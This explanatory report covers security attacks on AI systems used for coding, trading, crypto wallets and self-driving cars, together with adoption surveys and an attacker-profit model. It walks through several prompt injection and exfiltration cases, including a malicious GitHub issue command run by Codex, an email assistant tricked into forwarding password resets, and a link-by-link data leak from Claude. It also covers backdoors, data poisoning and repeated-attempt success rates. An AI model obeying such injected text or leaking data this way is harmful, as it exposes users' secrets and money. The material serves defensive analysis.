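# The use of AI in code generation, asset management and autonomous systems, and the attacks it attracts

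## The three fields and the ways an AI system can be attacked

Artificial intelligence (AI) has moved from giving advice to taking action in several lines of work, and three of them show the security consequences clearly. In code generation, AI writes and changes software. In asset management, which here includes payments and cryptocurrency wallets, it helps choose investments and moves money. In autonomous systems, it steers cars, drones and robots. An attacker who takes control of such a system can use whatever it can reach, such as a company's passwords, an account balance or a heavy machine in traffic. Attacks on AI systems are distinct from crimes that people commit with the help of AI, such as using a chatbot to write a phishing email, and from AI failures that nobody provoked.

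Much of the newer work in code and finance runs on AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, browse, send messages or move money as well as produce text. The software around the model sends it a prompt, checks the reply for a request to use a tool, runs that tool, and puts the result into the next prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, locates the weak point in that last step, because a result written by an attacker can hijack the agent into doing the attacker's task.

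### A coding agent

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a fairly typical coding agent. It runs in a developer's terminal or code editor, where it reads project files and web pages, edits code, and runs tests and shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). As of November 2026, Anthropic starts terminal sessions in "auto mode", in which a second model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those it rates unsafe. In the stricter manual mode, the agent starts with read-only access and asks before it edits files or runs most commands. It also asks before its file tools reach outside the project folder, but a shell command that the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Preventing this requires a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can read, change or contact.

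According to OpenAI's guide *Sandbox security*, code that an agent generates can use the files, credentials and network of the environment it runs in. On a developer's laptop, those credentials may include SSH keys, which are files that let whoever holds them log into other computers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* lists the theft of SSH keys among the things a sandbox prevents. The keys matter more than the laptop because an attacker may be able to use them to reach the company's servers, and from there the software it ships to customers.

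### Agents that can spend

In May 2026 Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, let customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. An agent can view account data, analyse a portfolio, watch for events such as analyst upgrades, and place orders, at first only for shares. It can trade only with the money in a separate account that the customer opens for it. This is an example of least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its current task needs. By October, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, customers had to approve each trade by default, although the company's risk notice still warned that trades might run without the customer's input on each one.

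An attacker who controls a trading agent can place orders but still needs a way to profit from them. One way would be to buy a thinly traded share and then get other people's agents to bid up its price.

A crypto wallet agent gives an attacker a shorter route to money. Base, a blockchain network, documents an agent wallet that can send USDC (a token that tracks the US dollar) to an address, swap tokens and pay for online services. The wallet's private keys, the secret codes that authorise payments, stay out of the text the model works from, so an attacker can't trick the agent into revealing them. This protection is only partial, because whoever controls the agent can have it send the money without having the keys. Logins can also outlast the task. The agent wallet from Circle, the company that issues USDC, keeps a session open for 28 days after one sign-in.

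How much an attacker can gain depends heavily on the agent's permissions. Coinbase, a crypto exchange, describes a wallet in which the agent can pay only for services that use x402, a protocol for automatic online payments. The agent can't send funds to arbitrary addresses or change the spending limits, which the user sets per call and per session. A thief would have to set up a paid service and get the agent to use it, and could take only as much as the limits allow. Circle's wallets can have similar rules, including transfer limits and lists of approved recipients.

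### A self-driving car

A self-driving car collects data from cameras and usually also from radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and satellite navigation. Many cars compare this data with a stored map. Trained models use the data to estimate where the lanes, signs, vehicles and people are. Planning software picks a path, and the controls steer, brake or accelerate, many times a second.

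Autonomous systems offer an attacker less to steal, but they offer influence over a moving object, which the attacker could stop, divert or crash. Someone attacking a coding agent has to get text into the model's input, while someone attacking a car may only need to stand at the roadside, because the car has to act on whatever its sensors pick up in public. Attacks on a shared map or a shared model could reach every car that uses it, but they require access to the operator's systems or its training data.

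### Attacks that go through the model

Prompt injection is text written by an attacker that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. For example, a customer might tell a bank's payment assistant that its transfer limit no longer applies. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the text in material the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, and the victim is usually the user. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a developer asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The report includes a command, supposedly to reproduce the bug. Codex runs the command, which sends the developer's last commit message (the note attached to the latest change) to an outside server. OpenAI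 keeps the agent's internet access off by default because of risks like this.

The text needn't be visible to a person. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a job applicant hiding an instruction to approve the application in a CV that a recruiter's model will score. Vassilev and colleagues list other disguises, such as encoding the instruction or planting a harmless-looking note that sends the model to a second page containing the real instruction. Because models do not firmly separate data from instructions internally, David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker can directly use every tool the model can call.

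An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model produce the wrong output. The standard examples come from driving. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made models mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, and others that made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes. Attackers with a copy of the model can calculate which small changes to an image shift the model's output most. Attackers without a copy can send the model many trial inputs and observe the outputs, or develop the alteration on a different model and hope it also works on the target, which it sometimes does.

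Sensor spoofing feeds false signals to a machine's sensors. For example, a transmitter that imitates navigation satellites can make a drone compute the wrong position. This differs from an adversarial example such as a doctored stop sign, which the camera captures accurately but the model misreads. With spoofing, the sensor reading itself is wrong, so even a flawless model would act on it.

Data poisoning means planting material in a model's training data or stored memory to change its later behaviour. In code generation, it can make a model suggest insecure code to programmers. Developers collect training text from an enormous number of websites, and an attacker doesn't need to control many of them. Some published datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new content there. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which leaves the model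 behaving normally until a particular word or pattern appears in its input. Ordinary testing is therefore a poor way to find it.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they already trust. A coding agent might install a popular code library that an attacker has tampered with. A trading firm might download a ready-made model that contains a backdoor and train it further on its own data. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived such further training. An attack can be both a poisoning and a supply-chain attack, since "poisoning" refers to what the attacker changes and "supply-chain" to how the change reaches the victim.

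Model theft is copying a model, or valuable details about it, without permission. A thief can take the model file itself or use "model extraction", which means querying the model and working backwards from its outputs. Researchers have recovered parts of the internal structure of commercial language models using only queries. A rival who could query an investment firm's pricing model might train an imitation on its outputs. Model theft causes commercial loss, and a good imitation also lets an attacker test adversarial examples in private.

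### Attacks on everything around the model

Many events labelled "AI attacks" involve no manipulation of a model. Someone steals a developer's password, finds a bug in a wallet company's web server, or breaks into the network that delivers updates to a fleet of cars. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's assessment, *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), uses a workable test. It calls a vulnerability an AI vulnerability if it exists only because the system contains AI, and a software vulnerability if it comes from the underlying software and would persist without the AI. Vassilev and colleagues make much the same distinction and leave attacks on the platform to ordinary cybersecurity.

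The distinction matters in practice because stolen passwords and server bugs have known remedies, while nobody has an equivalent patch for a model that follows the wrong text. Ignoring it also makes attacks on models look more common than they are, since a wallet company that lost money through a leaked key would have lost it whether or not it used an AI agent.

Some cases are hard to classify. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, discusses one from August 2026 in which a coding agent started malware. The agent's model then detected the compromise, but the safety classifier, which had let the malware start, blocked the command meant to stop it. Willison agreed with a reader that this was not classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attack worked on the agent's environment. OpenAI's GitHub example is also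 hard to classify, because the attack gets in by fooling the model, but an ordinary network rule determines whether any data gets out.

### How far a wrong action can be undone

Programmers keep a history of every change, so a team that notices bad code can usually restore the earlier version. Leaked secrets are harder to reverse, because a team can replace a leaked password but can't recall the copies or undo what the thief did in the meantime.

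Share trades can be hard to reverse. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, covers trades in listed shares that take place off an exchange. A FINRA officer can void such a trade, generally within 30 minutes of learning of it, but the decision depends mostly on price. To qualify outside normal market hours, a trade in a share worth more than $50 must be at least 6% away from a reference price, normally the last sale. For a share at $25 or below, the threshold is 20%. During market hours, when automatic price bands apply to most shares, FINRA reviews trades only in a few narrow situations, such as a failure of those bands. If a hijacked agent buys shares at the going price, the trade will therefore probably stand, even if the account's owner didn't want it.

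The owner can sell the shares again, and in a calm market the loss may be small, but it can grow when a system trades quickly and in large volumes. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm eventually lost more than $460 million, according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. No attacker was involved, but a hijacked trading system could cause its owner a similar loss.

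Credit and debit cards come with legal protections and a process for disputing a purchase. *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, explains that cryptocurrency payments typically can't be reversed and that the payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. If a thief takes control of an AI agent that manages a wallet and sends himself the money, the victim usually recovers it only if the thief gives it back. Contracts can also shift losses to customers, as Robinhood's terms do by making them bear all the risk of an agent's trading orders.

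Some of a vehicle's wrong actions can be corrected afterwards. A car that stops for a phantom obstacle can drive on, and an operator may recover a drone that landed in the wrong field. But a collision is permanent, and it can follow the bad decision within a second or two, too fast for anyone to review it. A bank can hold a suspicious payment overnight, but a car at speed can't wait, so its protection has to work before or during the manoeuvre.

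### What each kind of evidence can answer

Surveys and official statistics can measure how many firms and people rely on AI in each field, though respondents define "using AI" differently. They provide little information about attacks. Theory, mostly from economics and computer science, addresses why attackers would target these systems and which weaknesses are likely to last.

Experiments show whether an attack can work. They usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate means little without knowing what knowledge and access the attacker started with. In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the system, a worst case that researchers choose on purpose. In a black-box test, the attacker can only use the system from outside, which is closer to what most criminals face. The success rate also doesn't measure how often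 anyone tries the attack in practice.

Monitoring addresses that question by recording what attackers send to live systems, including the attempts that fail. Incident reports show that an attack has succeeded against a real victim and what damage it did, but only where somebody noticed and chose to disclose it. These reports were scarce for a long time. The UK assessment of 2024 had to combine real attacks with theoretical demonstrations to gather 23 case studies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider version of the problem: AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess.

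Tests of defences measure how much a defence lowers the attack success rate and how much it interferes with useful work. The most informative tests include an adaptive attack, which is one designed or repeatedly adjusted to beat the particular defence. Widely used machine-learning methods have no general proof of security, so a defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

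## What surveys and official figures show about reliance on AI

Most surveys of AI in business measure whether firms use it. What firms let AI do matters more for security, because that limits what an attacker can gain. Figures on this are scarcer than figures on use, and in finance they are much lower than the figures on use.

### Financial firms

The UK has the most useful recent figures on authority. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, published their fourth joint survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that replied, 86% used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results. Only 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about AI agents. Of those, 80% used agents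 and another 14% planned to introduce them within a year.

The survey distinguished four levels of authority for agents. Agents that support a human decision were in use at 80% of firms, agents that act within predefined rules at 46%, and agents with "conditional autonomy", which need a person to approve certain actions, at 22%. Only 2% reported broad autonomy, where an agent starts and completes actions with little real-time human involvement. Firms could evidently report more than one level, since the shares add up to well over 100%.

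The 2% figure represents two of the 105 firms. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participating firms only. Even in a random sample of that size, two positive answers would be consistent with a true share from well under 1% to about 7%. The 46% figure probably deserves more attention than it gets, because an agent that acts within rules is only as safe as those rules. If the rules allow payments to any recipient, a hijacked agent can steal without breaking them.

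Firms are most cautious about letting AI agents move money. DIGIT reports that at most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to place trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. Firms were more willing to use them for automated messages to customers, with 16% already doing so and 34% when planned uses are included. The most common agents were for office productivity and coding. An attacker who targets a British bank's AI agents is therefore more likely to find one that writes software than one that trades.

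Large firms elsewhere seem to set a similar limit. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Chinese news article *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, also considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited so far.

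This doesn't mean that people approve most trades. Conventional trading programs have sent orders without human approval for decades, and one such program caused the Knight Capital loss of 2012. A survey about AI can miss a fully automated trading system that runs on fixed rules.

The European Union's figures also show little AI in core investment work. In the third quarter of 2025, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and some national regulators surveyed 728 firms, mostly investment managers, investment firms and banks. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports that 45% had no AI use case, even in development. The other firms described 836 use cases, about half of them in production. Drafting, data processing and code generation were among the main uses. Only 54 cases, or about 6%, involved portfolio risk management (20), portfolio optimisation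 (19), algorithmic trading (10), high-frequency trading (3) or automated investment advice (2).

ESMA also asked about autonomy. Some 17% of the use cases involved AI agents. Across all use cases, 5% ran with a "human out of the loop", compared with 10% of those involving agents. Only about 14 of the roughly 42 systems that ran without a person were therefore agents. These counts give every system the same weight, although one trading system may handle more money than several hundred drafting assistants combined.

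In a third survey, this one global, the University of Cambridge questioned 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies) and 149 traditional financial institutions between October 2025 and January 2026. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of these 352 firms were adopting AI and 52% were adopting agents, but more than half of those adopting agents were still running pilots. The centre also surveyed companies that sell AI to the financial sector, and 24% said their most autonomous product was fully autonomous. Banks could buy such products, but the UK results suggest that few would currently let them run fully autonomously.

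### Why the headline shares differ

| Survey | Who answered | Use of AI | Use of agents | Highest level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, published October 2026 | 196 UK financial firms, 105 in full | 86% of firms | 80% of full responses | 2% of full responses |
| ESMA, third quarter of 2025 | 728 European securities firms | 55% of firms, including systems in development | 17% of use cases | 5% of use cases |
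| Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, October 2025 to January 2026 | 352 financial firms worldwide | 81% of firms, including pilots | 52% of firms, including pilots | Offered by 24% of AI vendors |

Part of the difference comes from who answered. At least 63% of the firms in ESMA's sample had fewer than 50 staff, and Portugal and Malta supplied 44% of the responses. Among ESMA's large firms, 96% used AI or planned to, while 65% of firms with ten or fewer staff had no use case. British statistics show a similar effect. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of financial and real-estate firms had adopted AI, while the regulators' 2024 survey put the share at 75% of financial firms. The government attributes the gap to larger firms adopting AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones, though the inclusion of estate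 agents and landlords may also have lowered the 21%.

Self-selection may bias results in the other direction. The Cambridge researchers distributed their questionnaire through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and they warn that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to reply. The UK share rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but the regulators caution against comparing these figures directly, because the respondents and the scope of the survey changed.

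Survey figures depend on definitions at least as much as on samples. In the Cambridge survey, 106 firms were at least piloting AI for "trading and portfolio intelligence", a category that can include a research tool with no access to the market. ESMA's 10 cases of algorithmic trading fall in a much narrower category.

The term "autonomy" is used even more loosely. CIO Dive, a trade publication, cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the UK survey. British firms are unlikely to be that different. More plausibly, the Alliance counted any freedom to act as autonomy, which would include the agents that 46% of the UK firms allow to act within predefined rules. The UK survey is the better guide to how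 much authority firms give agents because it separates the levels of autonomy, even though it had so few complete responses.

All of these surveys cover firms' own systems, so they don't count the agents that customers connect to a Robinhood account or a crypto wallet. Those agents can spend money more directly than most agents inside a bank. Some financial institutions already restrict third parties' automated access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter.

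### Software

For software, the best-known figures come from companies describing their own code. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of its new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives earlier figures of 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025. TechSpot reports that Anthropic's finance chief said Claude writes "90%-plus" of the company's code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, gave a figure of 100% in January 2026, but for one engineer's work, not the whole company's.

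These companies also sell AI coding tools, so high figures are good advertising, and outsiders can't check how the companies count. I wouldn't treat the figures as false, but they describe unusually heavy users.

Other corporate figures are weaker. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects. Meta aimed for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, but that target doesn't show how many changes agents actually assisted with.

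Surveys of programmers put AI's share of code at between 40% and 50%. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that JetBrains, which makes programming tools, found in 2026 that 90% of developers used coding agents every week and that AI generated 47% of new code. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, asked 1,149 technology professionals what share of code in 2025 AI had "generated or significantly assisted", and their average estimate was 42%, according to *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026). Under that wording, a programmer who accepts a few suggestions and writes the rest of a file could count the whole file.

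Direct measurements put AI's share of code at about a quarter. Second Talent, a recruitment firm, cites an analysis by the software companies GitClear and GitKraken of 623 million code changes, about a quarter of which showed measurable AI assistance. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers between November 2025 and February 2026, in which AI wrote 26.9% of production code (the code that runs in live products). The results are close, although they measure different things. Both may be too low, since code that a programmer copies from a chatbot can leave no trace for a tool to detect. They are also becoming outdated, since AI's share of production code had been 22% three months earlier and at that pace would have passed 40% by the end of 2026.

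None of these figures gives the share of code that enters a product without a person reading it, which would be the closest equivalent to the UK survey's 2%. Google says its engineers review and approve the AI's code, but that doesn't establish how closely they read it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance argues that the volume and speed of AI-generated code make manual review increasingly ineffective.

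A coding agent can also run commands on a developer's computer long before anyone reviews the finished code, so even careful review can't prevent the theft of SSH keys in the meantime. For that kind of attack, the 90% of developers who use agents weekly may be a more relevant figure than any estimate of AI's share of code.

### Cars, drones and robots

A robotaxi has more authority than almost any agent in finance, because it steers and brakes without human approval. Measuring how much robotaxis are used is therefore nearly the same as measuring how much authority they have, and a driverless trip is easy to define. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times its 2024 total, and 127 million driverless miles by September 2025. A recall it filed with the US road safety regulator in December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles,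 which gives a rough idea of the fleet's size at the time. Because use is growing so fast, the 2025 figures are best read as a minimum for late 2026.

Robot counts are a less useful measure of reliance on AI. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, put the number of industrial robots at work in 2024 at about 4.66 million, with 542,000 installed that year. But an industrial robot is usually defined as a reprogrammable machine that moves along three or more axes, and it needn't contain any AI. Many repeat the same programmed movement all day. An attacker could still tamper with such a robot through its control software, but an adversarial example wouldn't work because there is no model to fool. Drone registers have a similar limitation, because they list aircraft and owners but include little about how far each drone flies itself.

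### Dependence on outside vendors

Financial firms increasingly buy their AI from others. Third parties supplied 39% of all AI systems reported in the UK survey, up from 17% in 2022 and 33% in 2024, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Among high-materiality systems, which firms rate as their most important, the share rose from 35% in 2024 to 53%. These are shares of systems, and they mostly describe heavy users, since ten firms accounted for 43% of all the systems, while almost half of the firms reported ten or fewer. High-materiality systems made up only about 7% of the total, although their number had grown since 2024.

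The vendors in turn rely on a small group of suppliers, as do firms that build their own systems. The three largest providers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that UK firms reported. In ESMA's survey, 47% of firms named Microsoft as their top outside provider of AI services. In the Cambridge survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models. A single weakness in OpenAI's models could therefore affect most of the sample, although 76% is not a market share, because firms can use several models at once.

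Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Wraight reports that 77% of UK respondents claimed deep knowledge of their internally developed AI, against 24% for third-party systems. Some 81% relied instead on contracts and the vendor's assurances, and 54% had difficulty applying their usual model checks to vendors' models. Regulators often can't make up for this, since only 18% of those in the Cambridge survey collect data on which outside AI providers their firms depend on.

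### What firms say about cyber risk

Many financial firms see AI-related cyber risk as serious and expect it to grow. In the UK survey, 57% rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe, and 80% gave that rating for the next one to three years. Security and resilience concerns were also the most common major constraint on buying third-party AI, cited by 40%. In ESMA's survey, 46% of firms named cyber risk as a challenge. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

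In the Cambridge survey, 50% of financial firms and 57% of regulators placed "adversarial and AI-driven cyber threats" among the top risks, but only 35% of vendors did. This gap is a concern for the many firms that depend on vendors' assurances. Vendors might know their products' defences better than customers do, or they might have less to lose from an attack. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

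That category combines attacks on AI with attacks that use AI, so a bank worried about deepfake phone calls gives the same answer as one worried about prompt injection. The UK question about "AI-related cyber threats" could also mean either kind. Neither result shows how many firms fear an attack on their own AI systems or how many have suffered one.

Measuring exposure would take different questions, such as which agents read text from strangers, what passwords they can reach, and what they can do before a person steps in. A firm with one payment agent that reads customers' emails may be easier to rob than one with a hundred drafting tools, yet it would look less reliant on AI in every survey here. Some firms would struggle to answer these questions. Although 94% of those that completed the UK survey had firm-wide AI policies or standards, only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests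 for data leakage or periodic reviews of their systems, according to DIGIT. A firm that doesn't monitor its AI could report no attacks because it never noticed any.

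## Why wider use gives attackers more reason to attack

Criminals who want money will attack a system only if they expect to take more than they spend. With many attacks on AI, the amount they can take grows with the number of systems in use, while most of the cost stays the same. An attack that loses money today could therefore become profitable once enough people run the same kind of agent.

### The attacker's profit

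Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a toy model in which an attack is worth the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building the attack. Splitting the number of victims into the systems an attacker can reach and the chance of success against each one gives:

expected profit = N × p × v − c

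Here N is the number of reachable systems, p is the chance that the attack succeeds against any one of them, v is the average gain from a success, and c is the fixed cost of preparing the attack.

Suppose a criminal spends $5,000 developing a web page that hijacks one kind of AI agent. The page works on 2% of the agents that read it and earns $50 each time, so each agent reached is worth $1 on average. The attack breaks even at 5,000 agents. It loses $4,000 if only 1,000 agents read the page and gains $5,000 if 10,000 do. These figures are invented, but wider use can turn a real attack from a loss into a profit in the same way, even if neither the attack nor the defence changes.

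This works only if the cost stays roughly fixed as N grows. Herley (2016) calls such attacks scalable in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*. He notes that most types of attack are not scalable, because they take some work on each target. In the example, if that work costs more than $1 per agent, the attack loses money however many agents there are.

An attacker can write a prompt injection once, place it in a public web page or a popular code library, and reach many targets. To use a doctored road sign, someone has to travel to a particular road, the sign affects only the cars that pass it, and making a car swerve has no obvious cash value. The profit model therefore gives a strong reason to expect attacks on coding and payment agents, but a much weaker one to expect attacks on self-driving cars. The model leaves out attackers who aren't after money. Carlini and colleagues mention curiosity,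 ideology, disruption, spying and national security as other motives, and attackers with some of these motives may need only one success.

### Shared vendors raise N

N is smaller than the number of AI users, because it includes only the systems on which the same attack might work. Many firms rent the same few models, so an attacker could reuse much of the work from one firm against another. A single attack would not succeed against all of them, since their tools and permissions differ. But if ten thousand firms had each built their own model, an attacker might need a new method for every firm.

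Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack on an application with 10,000 users probably costs much less to develop than one on an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. Attackers have long preferred popular software for this reason, even though it is usually the best protected.

Attackers can also practise when their targets share a vendor, because they can buy the same agent and adjust an attack on their own account until it works. The vendor might notice the failed attempts, but the victims won't see them.

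Systems can share information as well as software. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) studied trading agents that read the same news feed. A fake post costs almost nothing to write, and reaching one more agent costs nothing extra. Wang and Saxena calculated that one post could cause each agent to place about $16,000 of orders. Fake posts also worked on models from several vendors, so a firm can't rely on changing vendors for protection. To profit from the orders, the attacker would have to trade ahead of the agents, which takes capital and a brokerage account. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate the gain at $10 per agent.

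### Wider access raises v

The gain from a hijacking rises when an agent's owner connects it to a customer database, a cloud account or a wallet. Raising this gain, v, from $50 to $500 in the example cuts the break-even point from 5,000 agents to 500, so an attack can become profitable even if the number of users doesn't grow.

A thief cares about the money he can keep, which may be much less than the victim loses. Herley argues that turning access into money is harder than it looks. Banks can reverse fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that can't be recalled. A mule is useful for only one or two transfers. Herley cites anecdotal reports that stolen logins sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar, and attributes this to the shortage of mules. Payments from an agent's crypto wallet typically can't be reversed,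 which removes much of this difficulty. A thousand dollars in such a wallet is therefore probably worth more to a thief than the same amount in a bank account.

### Why language models confuse instructions with data

SQL injection, an older attack of this kind, has a real fix. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a surname. If the visitor types SQL code instead, the database may run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never treats that text as code.

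Language models have no equivalent, as David C explains in the National Cyber Security Centre post. The operator's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can label the web page as untrusted, train the model to prioritize its operator, and filter out suspicious text. These measures make the model less likely to obey an attacker, but they don't create a boundary that software can enforce.

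David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add generative AI to most of their applications. SQL injection later became rare even though the number of websites kept growing, because programmers had a fix that made nearly all such attacks fail, and wider use is much more dangerous without one.

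Experts are less sure that the problem is permanent. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers it impossible to prevent prompt injection in the general case. A reader commented on the post that this may be true of current designs, which process a single stream of tokens, but that other designs seem possible. David C is also more cautious, seeing "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly fix it.

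Even a perfect boundary would leave agents vulnerable to lies. The fake news in Wang and Saxena's study contains no instructions. An agent that trades on it is doing its job with false information, much as a human trader might.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that this confusion lets an attacker steal data when the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An email assistant has all three. An attacker can email it a request to forward the user's password-reset messages and then delete them. If the model complies, the attacker can take over the user's other accounts.

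The outside channel is easy to overlook. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes how Ayush Paul got personal details out of Anthropic's Claude through a tool that could only read web pages. The tool blocked addresses the model had made up but followed links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told the model to find the user's profile by spelling out the name one link at a time. Each page the model opened gave Paul's server another letter, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer.

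Agents tend to acquire the trifecta as they become more useful. Someone might connect an agent to a document store one month and a web browser the next, and each connection can look harmless by itself. Willison worries particularly about users who combine tools from different makers, because no single vendor can then protect them.

Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks this kind of theft but usually makes the agent less useful. Other attacks don't require all three. To rob a payment agent, an attacker only needs the agent to read untrusted content and be able to pay. A coding agent can delete a company's files without reading a secret or contacting anyone.

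### What repeated attempts achieve

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability q, it fails with probability 1 − q. When the tries are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − q)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

At q = 1%, at least one of a hundred tries succeeds about 63% of the time. Similarly, if the criminal with the $5,000 web page could make ten free, independent tries on each agent, p would rise from 2% to about 18%, and the attack would break even at roughly 550 agents instead of 5,000.

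Real attempts are often not independent. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, notes that identical attacks on the same target usually all fail or all succeed. Language models respond with some randomness, so repeating the same text can still help, but less than the formula implies if some targets are much harder than others. In the extreme case where 5% of agents always fall for an attack and the rest never do, the average success rate is 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a hundred.

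Published tests show a milder version of this. The table compares the formula's predictions with results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and by Schneier. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier test, so they can't be compared directly with the others.

| Model | Success on one try | Success within several tries | If tries were independent |
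|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

In every row the attackers did worse than the formula predicts, though they still gained a lot from trying again. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses research that found that the gap between the average success rate and 100% shrinks as a power law as the number of tries grows. Each doubling of the tries removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the gap shrinks much more slowly than under the formula, where it declines exponentially.

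An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. In Lohn's extreme case, the first attempt against each defence fails but reveals exactly how to beat it, so the attacker gets through ten defences within 20 attempts.

Defenders also benefit from failed attempts if they notice them. In Lohn's example, there are 15 defences, each takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and each attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. Defenders remove any attacker they detect and repair whatever that attacker had broken. Even with 100,000 separate attackers, the chance that anyone gets through is below 5%. Layered defences can also help without detection. If an attack has to beat two independent defences that each fail 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries is only about 1%. However, two filters built on similar language models probably aren't independent,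 because the same text could fool both.

### Reasons to expect fewer attacks

An attack on AI has to pay better than the alternatives. A criminal who already earns a living from stolen passwords has little reason to learn prompt injection for the same money. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) points out that an attack that looks easy in a single case can be unprofitable at scale. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many attacks that work in a demonstration may fail to make money for the same reason.

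This argument seems strongest for ordinary users. Willison often says that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because a determined attacker will find the remaining 1%. Herley objects to this kind of reasoning because there are far too few attackers for each of two billion internet users to have a determined one. Both can be right, since a bank's payment agent may well be worth months of a criminal's time, while most people's personal agents will face only automated attacks.

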